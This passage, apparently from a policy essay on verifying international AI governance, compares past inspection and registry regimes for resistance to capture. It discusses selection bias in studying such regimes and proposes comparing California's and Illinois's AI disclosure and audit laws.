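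Cost also explains the cases less well than two other differences. One is the value of the result, which helps explain why somebody altered a ranking that cost almost nothing. The other is independent evidence, which helps explain why shipowners can't rely entirely on a friendly surveyor. In the EITI, too, a company that wanted to hide a payment would usually need the government to report the same false figure. That protection disappears if the two agree to lie, as an AI developer and its home state might.

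This reading could be wrong, and a seventh case could easily change it. With six cases and at least three possible explanations, it is easy to find a pattern that fits. The regimes also cover very different activities, and their members joined for different reasons.

### The regimes nobody sees

The missing cases are probably a bigger problem than the small number of cases. Suppose governments propose ten inspection regimes and ten cheap registries, and powerful parties dislike half of each. These parties block five of the inspection proposals during the negotiations, and the other five regimes run honestly. All ten registries start, but powerful parties later capture three. A researcher who looked only at working regimes would find capture in three of ten registries and none of the five inspection regimes. Inspection would seem much safer, although its opponents had blocked half of the proposals.

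The biological protocol left a visible record because diplomats spent six years on it. Governments may drop other proposals after a few private conversations, and those proposals would not appear on any list of regimes.

Weak measures create the opposite error, because a registry will look resistant to capture as long as nothing depends on it. Researchers would have to examine what happened after a measure began to trigger expensive duties or affect investment. Scandals are also an unreliable guide to capture, because some organisations are less likely to expose it. The changes to Doing Business became public because staff reported problems and the Bank paid for an outside investigation, which a more secretive organisation might never have done.

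Researchers on AI verification often study whether a measure is possible, which is a separate question from whether a powerful party could manipulate it. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and rates AI versions of them on technical, institutional and political feasibility and on how soon they could start. The example she rates most feasible is a public database of news, company announcements, research papers and chip shipments, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre scores low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

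These ratings don't measure resistance to capture, and the two could differ. If several independent groups had copied a database, a developer could not easily get an entry removed, but it could publish less in the first place. A compulsory hardware list would be harder to avoid, but the developer might persuade the central body to accept a false list.

American states could provide a better comparison from 2028, when many of the same firms will face both California's disclosure law and Illinois's yearly audit law. Researchers could record how often an audit contradicts a developer's own disclosures, how often developers replace their auditors after a critical report, and which of the two laws firms try harder to change. Researchers should start before the first audit, because developers may get the Illinois law weakened before 2028.
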